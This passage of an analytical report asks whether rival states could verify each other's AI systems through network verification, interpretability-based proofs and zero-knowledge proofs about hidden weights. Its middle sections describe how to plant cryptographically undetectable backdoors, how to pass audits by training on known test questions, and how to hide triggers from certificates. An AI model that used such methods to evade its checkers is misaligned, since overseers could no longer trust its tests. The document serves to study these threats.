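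| Generators of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 0.5 min | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 1.7 min | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The overall figure of 94 per cent doesn't mean very much. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which are easy to settle. The CIFAR-100 set, on the other hand, leaves out questions that a basic method could prove, so its results look worse than those from a random sample would. A high share of settled questions also doesn't show that the networks are safe, since most of the settled claims about the small image classifiers were false.

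A network's parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so the verifier only has to cover a five-dimensional range. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that has been used as a test problem since 2022. The 18 questions about it start with changes to a single pixel.

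The property typically proved about an image classifier is called robustness. It means that the network keeps its answer for one particular picture even if every colour value changes by a tiny amount, such as 1 part in 255. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, the proof covers an astronomical number of variations that would all look the same to a person, but it does not cover a different photograph.

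Another problem with using these results as evidence between states is that they are verdicts without checkable proofs. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces an input that breaks it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and generalises from them, shows why sampling isn't proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, marked 55 of its answers as faulty with no tolerance for rounding and 437 with a small tolerance. Requiring tools to supply a checkable proof for every property they claim to have proved is still a long-term goal of the competition. Until then, a checking state that accepted a verdict would be trusting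 its rival's software.

### Outputs and outcomes

Nearly all of these properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs, but a rival cares about outcomes in the world, such as whether the tank overflows or an aircraft crashes.

For the tank, "the adjustment $u$ always lies between −1 and 1" is a property of inputs and outputs, and would hold even if the pump were wired backwards. "The level stays between 3 and 7" is a property of outcomes, and its proof uses the equation $x' = x + u + d$, which describes the tank, not the network. Verifiers can handle such claims by treating the equation as a few extra layers of the network. For the competition's controllers with safety certificates, the proposers merged the controller, the physics and the safety condition into one large network and asked whether its outputs always have the right sign. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, but the results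 depend on the assumption that the physics built into the file is correct.

The assumption is much stronger when a network takes its input from a camera. One set of questions concerns a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on its taxiway. Nobody has a formula for every image that a camera might record, so the researchers who built the controller attached a second network that generates images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it doesn't cover a real taxiway with a puddle on it unless the second network can generate images of puddles.

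The gap is even wider for language models. Someone could in principle prove that a model never outputs a particular sentence, because that claim only relates inputs to outputs. Proving that nobody uses the model's answers to build a weapon would also require a mathematical description of the readers, because the result depends on who they are and what they already know.

### Language models

Developers of the leading closed models keep the models' sizes secret, but Moonshot AI's openly published Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, networks in which each part of the input can influence how the network processes every other part. Transformers are harder to verify than older designs. The two transformers in the competition's set of vision questions have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their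 proposers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component because verification would otherwise have been too difficult. The resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

A language model's input is a bigger obstacle to proof than its size. A text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{5000}$ forms. A small change to a picture is easy to define, but a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a text, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. So there is no natural small set of similar texts for which a proof would be useful.

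The competition's sentence classifiers show how researchers currently get around this. Each classifier has to recognise one kind of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the questions, use a language model to turn a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. They treat each list as a point, draw a box around the points, and ask whether the small classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions within 20 seconds each, and in 647 cases it found that the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

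An idealised transformer that has exact arithmetic and can write and reread unlimited text can carry out any computation. No program can decide in every case whether such a transformer will ever produce a given output, for the same reason that no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop. Real models have finite memory and rounded arithmetic, so trying every input would answer the question in principle, but $10^{5000}$ inputs are too many to try in practice.

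Work on full language models has begun. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards a form of bound propagation for large GPT models. Even if this work succeeded completely, the proving state could only bound a language model's outputs over a mathematically defined set of inputs, and it would still have to specify that set and say which outputs are dangerous.

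### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bound propagation ignores what a network has learned. Another approach is to work out how the network does its task and base the proof on that, as Gross and colleagues tried to do in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand.

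The transformers had a single layer and a very simple task, outputting the largest number in a list. The property to be proved was a lower limit on accuracy, the share of lists the network answers correctly. One way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest possible proof, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

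An explanation of the network can replace most of these runs. If a researcher finds that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, it may be enough to check that the larger number in each pair gets sufficiently more attention and that the network copies each single number correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a limit guaranteed even in the worst case. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This is attractive between rivals because the checking state wouldn't have to believe the proving state's account of how its AI works.

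Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter limits. They couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-up papers, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, but a one-layer network that finds the largest number is still very far from a language model.

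Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. An explanation never accounts for a network completely, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose 1,000 leftover terms can each shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 0.3. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output in the same direction, and that total of 10 can easily be too large for the proof to show anything useful. In a deep network, the leftover terms from one layer also pass into the next.

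Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case. This could be sensible for a developer studying its own model. It looks much more dangerous between rivals, because the state that trained the network could have made the leftover terms line up on an input of its choice.

A lower limit on accuracy has a similar weakness. A proof that the network is right on at least 99.9 per cent of the 16.8 million lists allows for more than 16,000 wrong answers without identifying them, and someone could hide a trigger in just one.

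### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir made this worry precise in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first construction can plant a backdoor in any model. It uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check.

The party that trains the model adds a component that checks fine details of each input, such as the last digit of every pixel value. If these details form a valid signature of the rest of the input, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Anyone with the secret signing key can trigger the backdoor by changing almost any input imperceptibly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which modern cryptography is designed to make infeasible. A checking state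 could therefore send the model questions for years and see no difference from a model without the backdoor.

An inspector who could read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor from such an inspector, but only for one family of methods, in which the network computes many random features of the input and learns only how to combine them. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, and the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept. Their result about testing applies to models of every kind, while their result about inspection applies to a much narrower class that doesn't include ordinary large language models. A state checking one of those models would still be unwise to rely on inspection, because nobody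 has a dependable way to inspect a trillion weights.

Some backdoors are easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from those that an attacker plants by slipping bad examples into the training data. It cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them first. These results help an owner who suspects a supplier. But a rival state controls all of its own training and can choose the kind of backdoor that is hardest to find, and the checking state can't remove a backdoor from a model it doesn't have.

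A proof over all inputs would help if it covered the right property. Suppose somebody adds a few neurons to the tank controller so that it pumps in 5 metres of water when the level is exactly 4.817263 metres. A tester who tries every whole centimetre will miss this, but the interval from 3 to 7 metres is no longer a valid certificate, because one step from that level raises the water to at least 8.8 metres.

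If the controller instead does nothing for one step at the same level, the next level is between about 3.8 and 5.8 metres. The certificate remains valid and the hidden behaviour stays in place. The pause may be harmless, or it may be a signal to someone watching the pump. The proof rules out every trigger that would break the stated property, but no others. Similarly, a robustness proof rules out triggers within a tiny distance of one picture, but an unrestricted trigger can be anywhere else.

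A rival learns little from a missing proof. If a model has a cryptographic backdoor, a verifier can't prove the safety property, because it is false, and can't find the trigger, because that would amount to forging a signature. The verifier runs out of time, as it does with large models that have no backdoor. A missing proof would be a warning sign only if honest developers could normally produce one.

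### Could better provers and better networks change the scale?

Verification tools have improved. When Katz and colleagues first examined the ACAS Xu networks, some questions took days to answer and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN answered 64.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 questions in 2025 and 80 per cent in 2026, although the questions were probably not identical.

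AI has also started to build verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. This is impressive, given that the winning tool builds on many years of research by several universities. But Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it ran into the same limits as the other tools. Its result is good evidence that verification software will become cheap, and weaker evidence that AI will find a fundamentally better method.

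Optimists also argue that developers can make networks easier to verify by training them so that their bounds stay tight, which researchers call certified training. The 2026 competition included six image classifiers of this kind from Konstantin Kaulen. The best of the smaller ones for CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent of test images, its answer is both correct and proved to stay the same under changes of up to 2 parts in 255. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures for the same design fall to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks without any guarantee classify well over 90 per cent of these images correctly, so making a network provable greatly reduces its accuracy.

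Certified training hasn't removed the problem of scale either. Kaulen gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about his six networks, and it left 2,994 unsettled. Widening the network trained for the smaller image changes raised its ordinary accuracy by about two points, but it also raised the share of unsettled questions from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent and lowered the share of images with a proof. Kaulen selected 60 questions of varying difficulty for the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

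A network's design can also make proofs harder. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but more of its neurons switch on and off within the range in question, which gives the verifier much more work. Li and Nguyen built it to produce harder test problems. The tool is encouraging for optimists in one respect, because it confirms that provability depends partly on how a network is written and not just on what it does. But a state that wanted an excuse for having no certificate could use the same method.

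Whether the optimists are right depends mostly on whether large trained networks have a structure that a short proof can use. The theorem of Katz and colleagues doesn't exclude this, and the compact proofs are a small piece of evidence for it. If the structure exists, strong AI provers might find it much faster than people have. But if much of what a language model knows sits in weights that no short explanation captures, a better prover will run into the same compounding errors. Proofs seem likely to cover considerably larger controllers and classifiers within a few years, but quite unlikely to cover general-purpose models soon if those models weren't designed to be provable. A state could try to build its most capable AI from provable parts from the start, but present evidence suggests that its system would be weaker than that of a rival that didn't.

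## Can a proof be checked without seeing the model?

Checking a certificate like the tank's requires the network's weights, which no state will hand over for its best AI. With cryptography, a state can instead publish a short value that commits it to one set of weights, then prove statements about those weights without revealing them. This now works even for very large language models when the statement is about a single output, but only for small networks when it is about every input.

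### Commitments

The short value is a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

$$\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho),$$

where $m$ is the secret file and $\rho$ is a fresh random number. A commitment has to be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about $m$, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find a different file that fits the same com.

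The simplest way to make a commitment is with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of, say, 256 bits, so that nobody can find two files with the same string. The state hashes its weights together with $\rho$. Without $\rho$, the result would be binding but might hide very little. If the secret were a tank controller's gain, to three decimal places between 0 and 10, a rival could hash all 10,001 possible controllers and see which one matches. A long random $\rho$ makes this search infeasible.

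The commitments used in proofs are more complex, because the state must be able to prove things about the weights later. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to models of up to 13 billion parameters takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, which is practical because a state commits to each model only once. The commitment alone does not show that the state runs the committed model.

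### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose the proving state has committed to three secret numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and wants to prove that $c = a + b$. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime $p$, so only remainders after division by $p$ count.

1. The proving state picks random masks $m_a$ and $m_b$, sets $m_c = m_a + m_b$, and commits to all three.
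2. The checking state sends a random number $r$.
3. The proving state reveals $s_a = m_a + ra$, $s_b = m_b + rb$ and $s_c = m_c + rc$. Some kinds of commitment let the checker confirm that these sums use the committed numbers, without opening any of them.
4. The checker accepts if $s_a + s_b = s_c$.

If the statement is true and both sides follow the steps, the checker always accepts. Cryptographers call this completeness.

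Soundness means that a cheating prover almost always fails. Here

$$s_a + s_b - s_c = (m_a + m_b - m_c) + r(a + b - c),$$

and if $a+b \ne c$, only one value of $r$ makes this zero. The proving state had to fix its masks before it saw $r$, so it gets away with a lie with probability $1/p$. For a prime near $2^{31}$, that is about one in two billion.

The proof is also zero-knowledge. The masks are random, so $s_a$ and $s_b$ are random too, and $s_c$ is their sum. The checking state could have made up three such numbers on its own, so it learns nothing about $a$, $b$ or $c$ from receiving them. The general definition likewise requires that a program without the secret be able to produce exchanges that look just like the real ones.

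Ordinary soundness isn't quite enough when the model is hidden. Infinitely many files share each 256-bit hash, so some safe network almost certainly fits any commitment, even if the committed network is dangerous. Proving only that a safe network fits the commitment is therefore nearly worthless. Luck and colleagues require knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must possess such a network. Because the commitment is binding, that network must be the one the state committed to.

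In practice, the proving state usually computes $r$ by hashing its earlier messages. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time. This also protects the proving state, because a hostile inspector can no longer choose $r$ to extract the weights. Luck and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the rules, but point out that proofs of this kind would extend their guarantee to an auditor who doesn't. But a cheating state can now try masks in private until the hash gives a lucky $r$, so an error probability of one in two billion is far too high. *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), reduces the error for each round to $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$.

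### From a network to arithmetic

Most proof systems handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, but networks use decimals and functions such as ReLU. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each number by a scaling factor and rounds the result to a whole number.

Suppose the tank controller's gain is 0.687 instead of 0.5 and the level is 6.203 metres. In thousandths, these are 687 and 6203. The second neuron outputs $6203 - 5000 = 1203$, and the controller removes $687 \times 1203 = 826{,}461$ millionths of a metre. To return to thousandths, the proving state divides by 1,000, which gives 826 with a remainder of 461. It commits to both numbers and proves that

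$$826{,}461 = 1000 \cdot 826 + 461, \qquad 0 \le 461 < 1000.$$

The limit on the remainder is essential. Without it, the state could claim that the controller removed nothing and report a remainder of 826,461.

A lookup proves the limit by showing that a committed number occurs somewhere in a public table, here the numbers from 0 to 999, without revealing where. Lookups also work for curved functions, using a table that pairs each possible input $z$ with its output $f(z)$. ReLU needs no such table, because $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when $y \ge 0$, $y - z \ge 0$ and $y(y-z) = 0$.

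Most of the computation in a large network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications. The checking state can test a claimed product $C = AB$ with about three million, by picking a random vector $v$ and comparing $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. A wrong $C$ is very unlikely to pass. The sumcheck protocol, which most recent systems use, extends this idea so that the checking state never has to handle the matrices.

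Arithmetic modulo a prime gives a cheat one more way to pass off a false result. If $p$ were 101, the false claim $60 + 60 = 19$ would pass, because 120 leaves a remainder of 19. Solberg points out that adding up $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers can give a result near $2^{29}$, and the prime is only about $2^{31}$. Sable therefore proves limits on its intermediate quantities to show that none of them wraps around.

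Rounding also changes the model. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) names lost precision as a general drawback of fixed-point methods. On a standard collection of text, Sable's whole-number version of a language model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals. The loss is tolerable, but the proving state has to run the rounded version because the proof covers only that version.

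### One output or every input

Inference proofs and property proofs about a hidden model are easy to confuse. An inference proof shows that the committed model gave output $y$ on input $x$, for example that the tank controller removed 0.826 metres of water when the level was 6.203 metres. A property proof shows that the committed model meets the specification on every input in some set, for example that the controller keeps the water between 3 and 7 metres from every starting level in that range.

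Most zero-knowledge machine learning produces inference proofs, each of which amounts to one trustworthy test result. These proofs stop the proving state from inventing answers or switching models between questions, which matters a lot between rivals. But even a million such tests can miss a backdoor if nobody tried its trigger.

Honest test results can mislead even without a backdoor. Luck and colleagues consider a company that sees the test questions before it commits to its model, and constructs training data so that a model honestly trained on them does well on those questions and badly on others. Without any failure in the cryptography, one such model passed a test that required 99 per cent accuracy but scored less than 30 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind. Of nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six were at least partly open to this kind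 of attack. They propose making the company commit to its model before the questions are drawn, and drawing new questions for each audit. A checking state should insist on this order, although the result would still be a statistical estimate.

### What inference proofs cost

Proving inference takes much less computation than it did in 2024. The table combines figures from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and Solberg. Solberg also describes the earlier zkLLM and FlashProve, a system from the AI developer Anthropic.

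| System | Language model | Proving time or speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | up to 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per inference | yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds for one token | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 tokens per second | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | no |

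The two systems run on different machines and prove different things. FlashProve processes texts of 1,024 tokens, but by default each proof certifies only the next token. Sable certifies a complete reply, including the random choices made in generating it, but reveals some information about the weights. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a 4,096-token text, the computing costs 6.4 cents, and checking the 135-mebibyte proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

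Some published claims call for caution. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers separately, but it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines Attestable, a start-up that claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. As of August 2026, Attestable hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

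Even so, with the published systems, a state could now offer to prove selected outputs of a very large model at modest cost. It is unlikely to prove them all, because the overhead is a factor of 40 or more.

### Models that prove their own answers

An inference proof shows where an answer came from, but not that the answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit and colleagues train models to demonstrate that an answer is right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a fixed, hand-written program questions the model about each answer.

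Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove it, the model supplies the numbers $-1$ and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that $-1 \cdot 84 + 3 \cdot 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must therefore also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker doesn't need the model's weights or any information about who trained it or why.

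This arrangement is attractive to rivals, but its scope is narrow. A model that answers most questions well may still fail to convince the checker on some. Accepting one answer also doesn't show that the next is correct, so the checker has to examine each answer before anyone acts on it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the method relies on hand-crafted checkers, so somebody must first define a correct answer precisely. That is easy for common divisors, but nobody has such a definition for safe military advice.

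### Running a network verifier inside the proof

One way to prove a property of a hidden model is to run a network verifier on it and prove in zero knowledge that the verifier ran correctly. Zhong and colleagues' PANDA system does this with CROWN, a standard algorithm for bound propagation. The proving state runs CROWN privately, then commits to the model's weights and to every bound it computed. It then proves that each step of the arithmetic is correct and that the final bound lies within the agreed limit.

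The proof doesn't have to repeat CROWN's search for good bounds, because checking a pair of straight lines is easier than finding them. For ReLU, the lines are valid bounds if the upper one meets the function at both ends of the neuron's range and the lower one passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. For S-shaped functions, it is enough to check a line at the two ends of the range and at the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

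Keeping the weights secret complicates this check. A point outside the neuron's range shouldn't matter, but a proof that revealed which points lie outside would leak the range, which depends on the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore replaced the separate cases with a single set of inequalities that CROWN's lines satisfy in every case.

The largest networks Zhong and colleagues tested recognise handwritten digits and have 2.9 million parameters. For one with ReLU neurons, producing a proof took 226 seconds on a single processor core. The proof was 17 megabytes and took less than 10 seconds to check. Running CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds, so keeping the network private multiplied the computing time by about 500. Proofs for small sentence classifiers, of the kind used in the verification competition, took 20 to 23 seconds each. The tests used versions of the cryptographic protocols without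 the zero-knowledge property, which they expect to add only a small constant factor.

Each proof covers tiny changes to one public picture. But PANDA's general form allows any linear limit on the outputs over a box of inputs. The tank claim fits this form if the tank's equation is added to the network as an extra layer and the box is the interval from 3 to 7 metres. The method's usual rule for choosing the lower line also gives the slope of 1 that made bound propagation succeed on the tank.

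Rounding could spoil such a proof. With a gain of 0.5, the tank has no margin, so a proof that allowed even a millimetre for rounding would fail. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on their networks and found it small, but they didn't prove that a certificate for the rounded network carries over to the original. They also discuss Azkaban, a 2026 system by Das and colleagues that accounts for rounding rigorously but makes proofs slower and much larger. For a rival, the rigour is probably worth it, because the state providing the proof could choose weights that make the rounding errors add up.

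PANDA's main predecessor, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), was much more limited. It lets a company prove that its model is fair while keeping the model confidential. But it goes through the neurons' possible on-and-off patterns, the number of which grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and according to Zhong and colleagues it can handle only about 100 parameters. On a network with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, it took about twice as long as PANDA, although its proofs were smaller and quicker to check. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof but gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which is less useful against an opponent who may have hidden a rare trigger.

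The checking state may also want to keep its inputs secret, because they show what it fears. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the model from the checker and the inputs from the model's owner by running CROWN as a joint computation. However, the system assumes that the owner follows the protocol, and a rival state can't rely on that.

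### Proving knowledge of a certificate

The proving state can also find a certificate by any method and then prove that it has one the checker would accept. This keeps the verifier and the certificate secret, and the computation needed for the proof depends on the certificate's length rather than on how hard it was to find.

ZKUNSAT, which Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, introduced, does this for yes-or-no logic. It proves that a list of conditions has no solution. In the earlier four-condition example, one step derived "$p$" from "$p$ or $q$" and "$p$ or not $q$". In simplified form, ZKUNSAT gives each term a number, say 1 for $p$, 2 for $q$ and 3 for not $q$, and turns each condition into a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of its terms. The step is valid if

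$$(X-1)(X-2) = C(X)\,(X-2), \qquad (X-1)(X-3) = C(X)\,(X-3),$$

where $C(X) = X - 1$ stands for the conclusion. The checker tests both equations at a random value of $X$ with all the polynomials hidden. The proof also has to show that the conditions it uses come from the original list or from earlier steps, without revealing which ones.

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes ZKUNSAT as a method for public formulas. But if a network is secret, a formula that describes it must be secret too, because the formula contains the network's weights. The proving state must also show that this hidden formula faithfully translates the committed network and the public specification. Otherwise, the state could prove a true statement about a different, harmless formula.

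*ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach from pure logic to formulas that combine it with other theories, such as arithmetic, which is closer to what network verification requires. If both the multipliers in a Farkas certificate and the network's weights are secret, for instance, the checker has to confirm only that the multipliers aren't negative and that certain sums of products have the right values. Lookups and multiplication of hidden values can handle both checks. The larger difficulty is the number of branches in a proof from a tool like Marabou, because the zero-knowledge proof has to cover every branch.

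For richer mathematics, *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) lets someone prove that they have a Lean proof of a public theorem without revealing the proof. One suggested use is to show that a secret program is safe when the safety proof would reveal its source code. For an AI with secret weights, the public theorem can't contain the weights, so it would have to state that the file behind a given commitment meets the specification. The Lean proof would then have to include the calculation of the commitment from billions of weights, which looks impractical. It would probably be better to prove a general theorem openly, such as "every controller of this form that satisfies these inequalities is safe", and to use a zero-knowledge proof only to show that the secret controller satisfies the inequalities.

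Some safety claims have a more complicated form, such as "for every action the AI could take, the operators have some response that stops it." Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Zero‑Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, present the first practical zero-knowledge method for yes-or-no formulas that alternate between "every" and "some" in this way. The method would be useful here if anyone could write such a claim about a real AI as a formula.

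PANDA reports the best measurements on hidden networks, but certificates are more promising between rivals because the proving state can use any verifier it has, including secret AI tools. Neither approach overcomes the limits of verification. FlashProve can certify single outputs of a model about 140,000 times as large as the biggest network for which PANDA proved a property. The main obstacle to proving a property of such a large model is that nobody can do it even with full access to the weights.

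### A tank with a secret gain

Now suppose that the tank controller has a secret gain $k$ in place of 0.5:

$$u = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5).$$

The rival knows this formula, the tank's equation, the limit of 1 metre on the disturbance, and the safe range from 3 to 7 metres. The proving state has committed to $k$. The same calculation as before gives $x' - 5 = (1-k)(x-5) + d$, so the water stays in range if

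$$|1-k| \cdot 2 + 1 \le 2.$$

This holds exactly when $k$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Working in thousandths, the proving state has to show that $1000k - 500$ and $1500 - 1000k$ are both in a table of the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. That takes two lookups, and the rival sees only masked numbers.

The rival has still learned that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It learned this from the statement being proved, not from the proof, because the statement is true only of gains in that range. Better cryptography could not prevent this, since every controller of this form with a gain outside the range would let the water leave the safe levels for some disturbance.

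Further questions reveal more. A proof that the level stays within $w$ metres of 5, if it starts there, requires

$$|1-k| \le 1 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.687. The rival asks about the range from 3.5 to 6.5 metres, where $w = 1.5$, and gets a proof. It then asks about 3.6 to 6.4 metres, where $w = 1.4$, and the proving state has to admit it has none. If the rival knows that a proof exists whenever the claim is true, it can infer that $k$ is either between 0.667 and 0.714 or between 1.286 and 1.333. A few more questions would narrow both intervals.

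A treaty should fix the list of statements to be proved before anyone proves anything, because a state that could ask unlimited follow-up questions could slowly extract the model. Each state should treat every item on the list as a disclosure. The treaty also needs rules for refusals, because when a state answers every easy question and refuses one, the refusal usually reveals the answer.

### What else leaks

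PANDA makes the network's architecture and the size of each layer public. A rival would value this information, since developers often guard a leading model's design more closely than its approximate size. Zhong and colleagues suggest hiding the network's true dimensions by padding it with dummy layers and weights, though every proof would then take more computation. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods require the checker to know the architecture, and propose a design that hides it.

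Proof sizes and proving times can also reveal a model's size. Among PANDA's ReLU networks for handwritten digits, proofs grew from 3 megabytes for the smallest network to 17 megabytes for the largest. A state that wants to hide its model's size would have to pad the proofs to a fixed length and send them on a fixed schedule. A new commitment also reveals to the rival that the state has a new model. Inference proofs normally reveal the questions and answers, which a rival could collect to train an imitation of the model.

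Leaks can also build up over time. Solberg estimates that a system like Sable, which reveals some values derived from the weights in every proof, would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. An agreement could easily include limits like these, but someone would have to count the proofs.

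### Setup, quantum computers and bugs

Some proof systems with very short proofs need public parameters that someone computes from a secret random number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which several parties each contribute a secret and then destroy it, so that a forger would need all of the secrets. This suits two rivals well, because if both take part, each has to trust only itself. A country that joins the agreement later would need a new ceremony and new proofs, since the two founders might have colluded. States could also use a proof system that needs no such ceremony. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes one and applies it to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Systems like Sable that rely on hash functions don't need a ceremony either.

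Quantum computers are a longer-term concern. PANDA's commitments use elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could find a second set of weights that fits the same commitment. The computer's owner could then forge proofs, and would have a strong reason to keep the machine secret. Known quantum algorithms weaken hash functions much less, so hash-based systems are safer for a treaty meant to last decades, even though their proofs are larger.

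No commitment can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If only one file matches the commitment, an opponent with unlimited power can find it by trying every file, and if many files match, an owner with unlimited power can switch between them. A commitment much shorter than the weights always matches many files, so the checking state has to rely on its rival's computing power being limited. It should ask for a large security margin, and for fresh proofs under a new system if the old one begins to look weak.

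Bugs are the most immediate danger, and they can hurt either side. If the designers of a proof system forget a range check, the proving state can pass off a false calculation, as with the oversized remainder in the tank example. If a program uses the same mask $m$ for two challenges $r$ and $r'$, the rival receives $s = m + ra$ and $s' = m + r'a$, and can compute the secret as

$$a = \frac{s - s'}{r - r'}.$$

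Machine-checked mathematics helps with part of this. *ArkLib* is a growing library of proof systems formally verified in Lean. Anthropic's researchers proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

Each state should write the program that protects it, so the checking state should write the checker and the proving state should write the program that handles its weights. Both states must use the same proof system rules and the same translation of the network into arithmetic. A mistake in these shared parts is more dangerous than one in either program, because whoever finds it first gains by keeping quiet. An agreement could reduce that incentive by requiring the proving state to keep its committed weights and to prove every statement again whenever either side reports a flaw.

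## How would the rival know the proof describes the system in use?

A state could commit to a tank controller with a gain of 0.687, prove in zero knowledge that this controller keeps the water between 3 and 7 metres, and then connect the pump to a different controller. The proof would still be valid, because it applies only to the committed controller.

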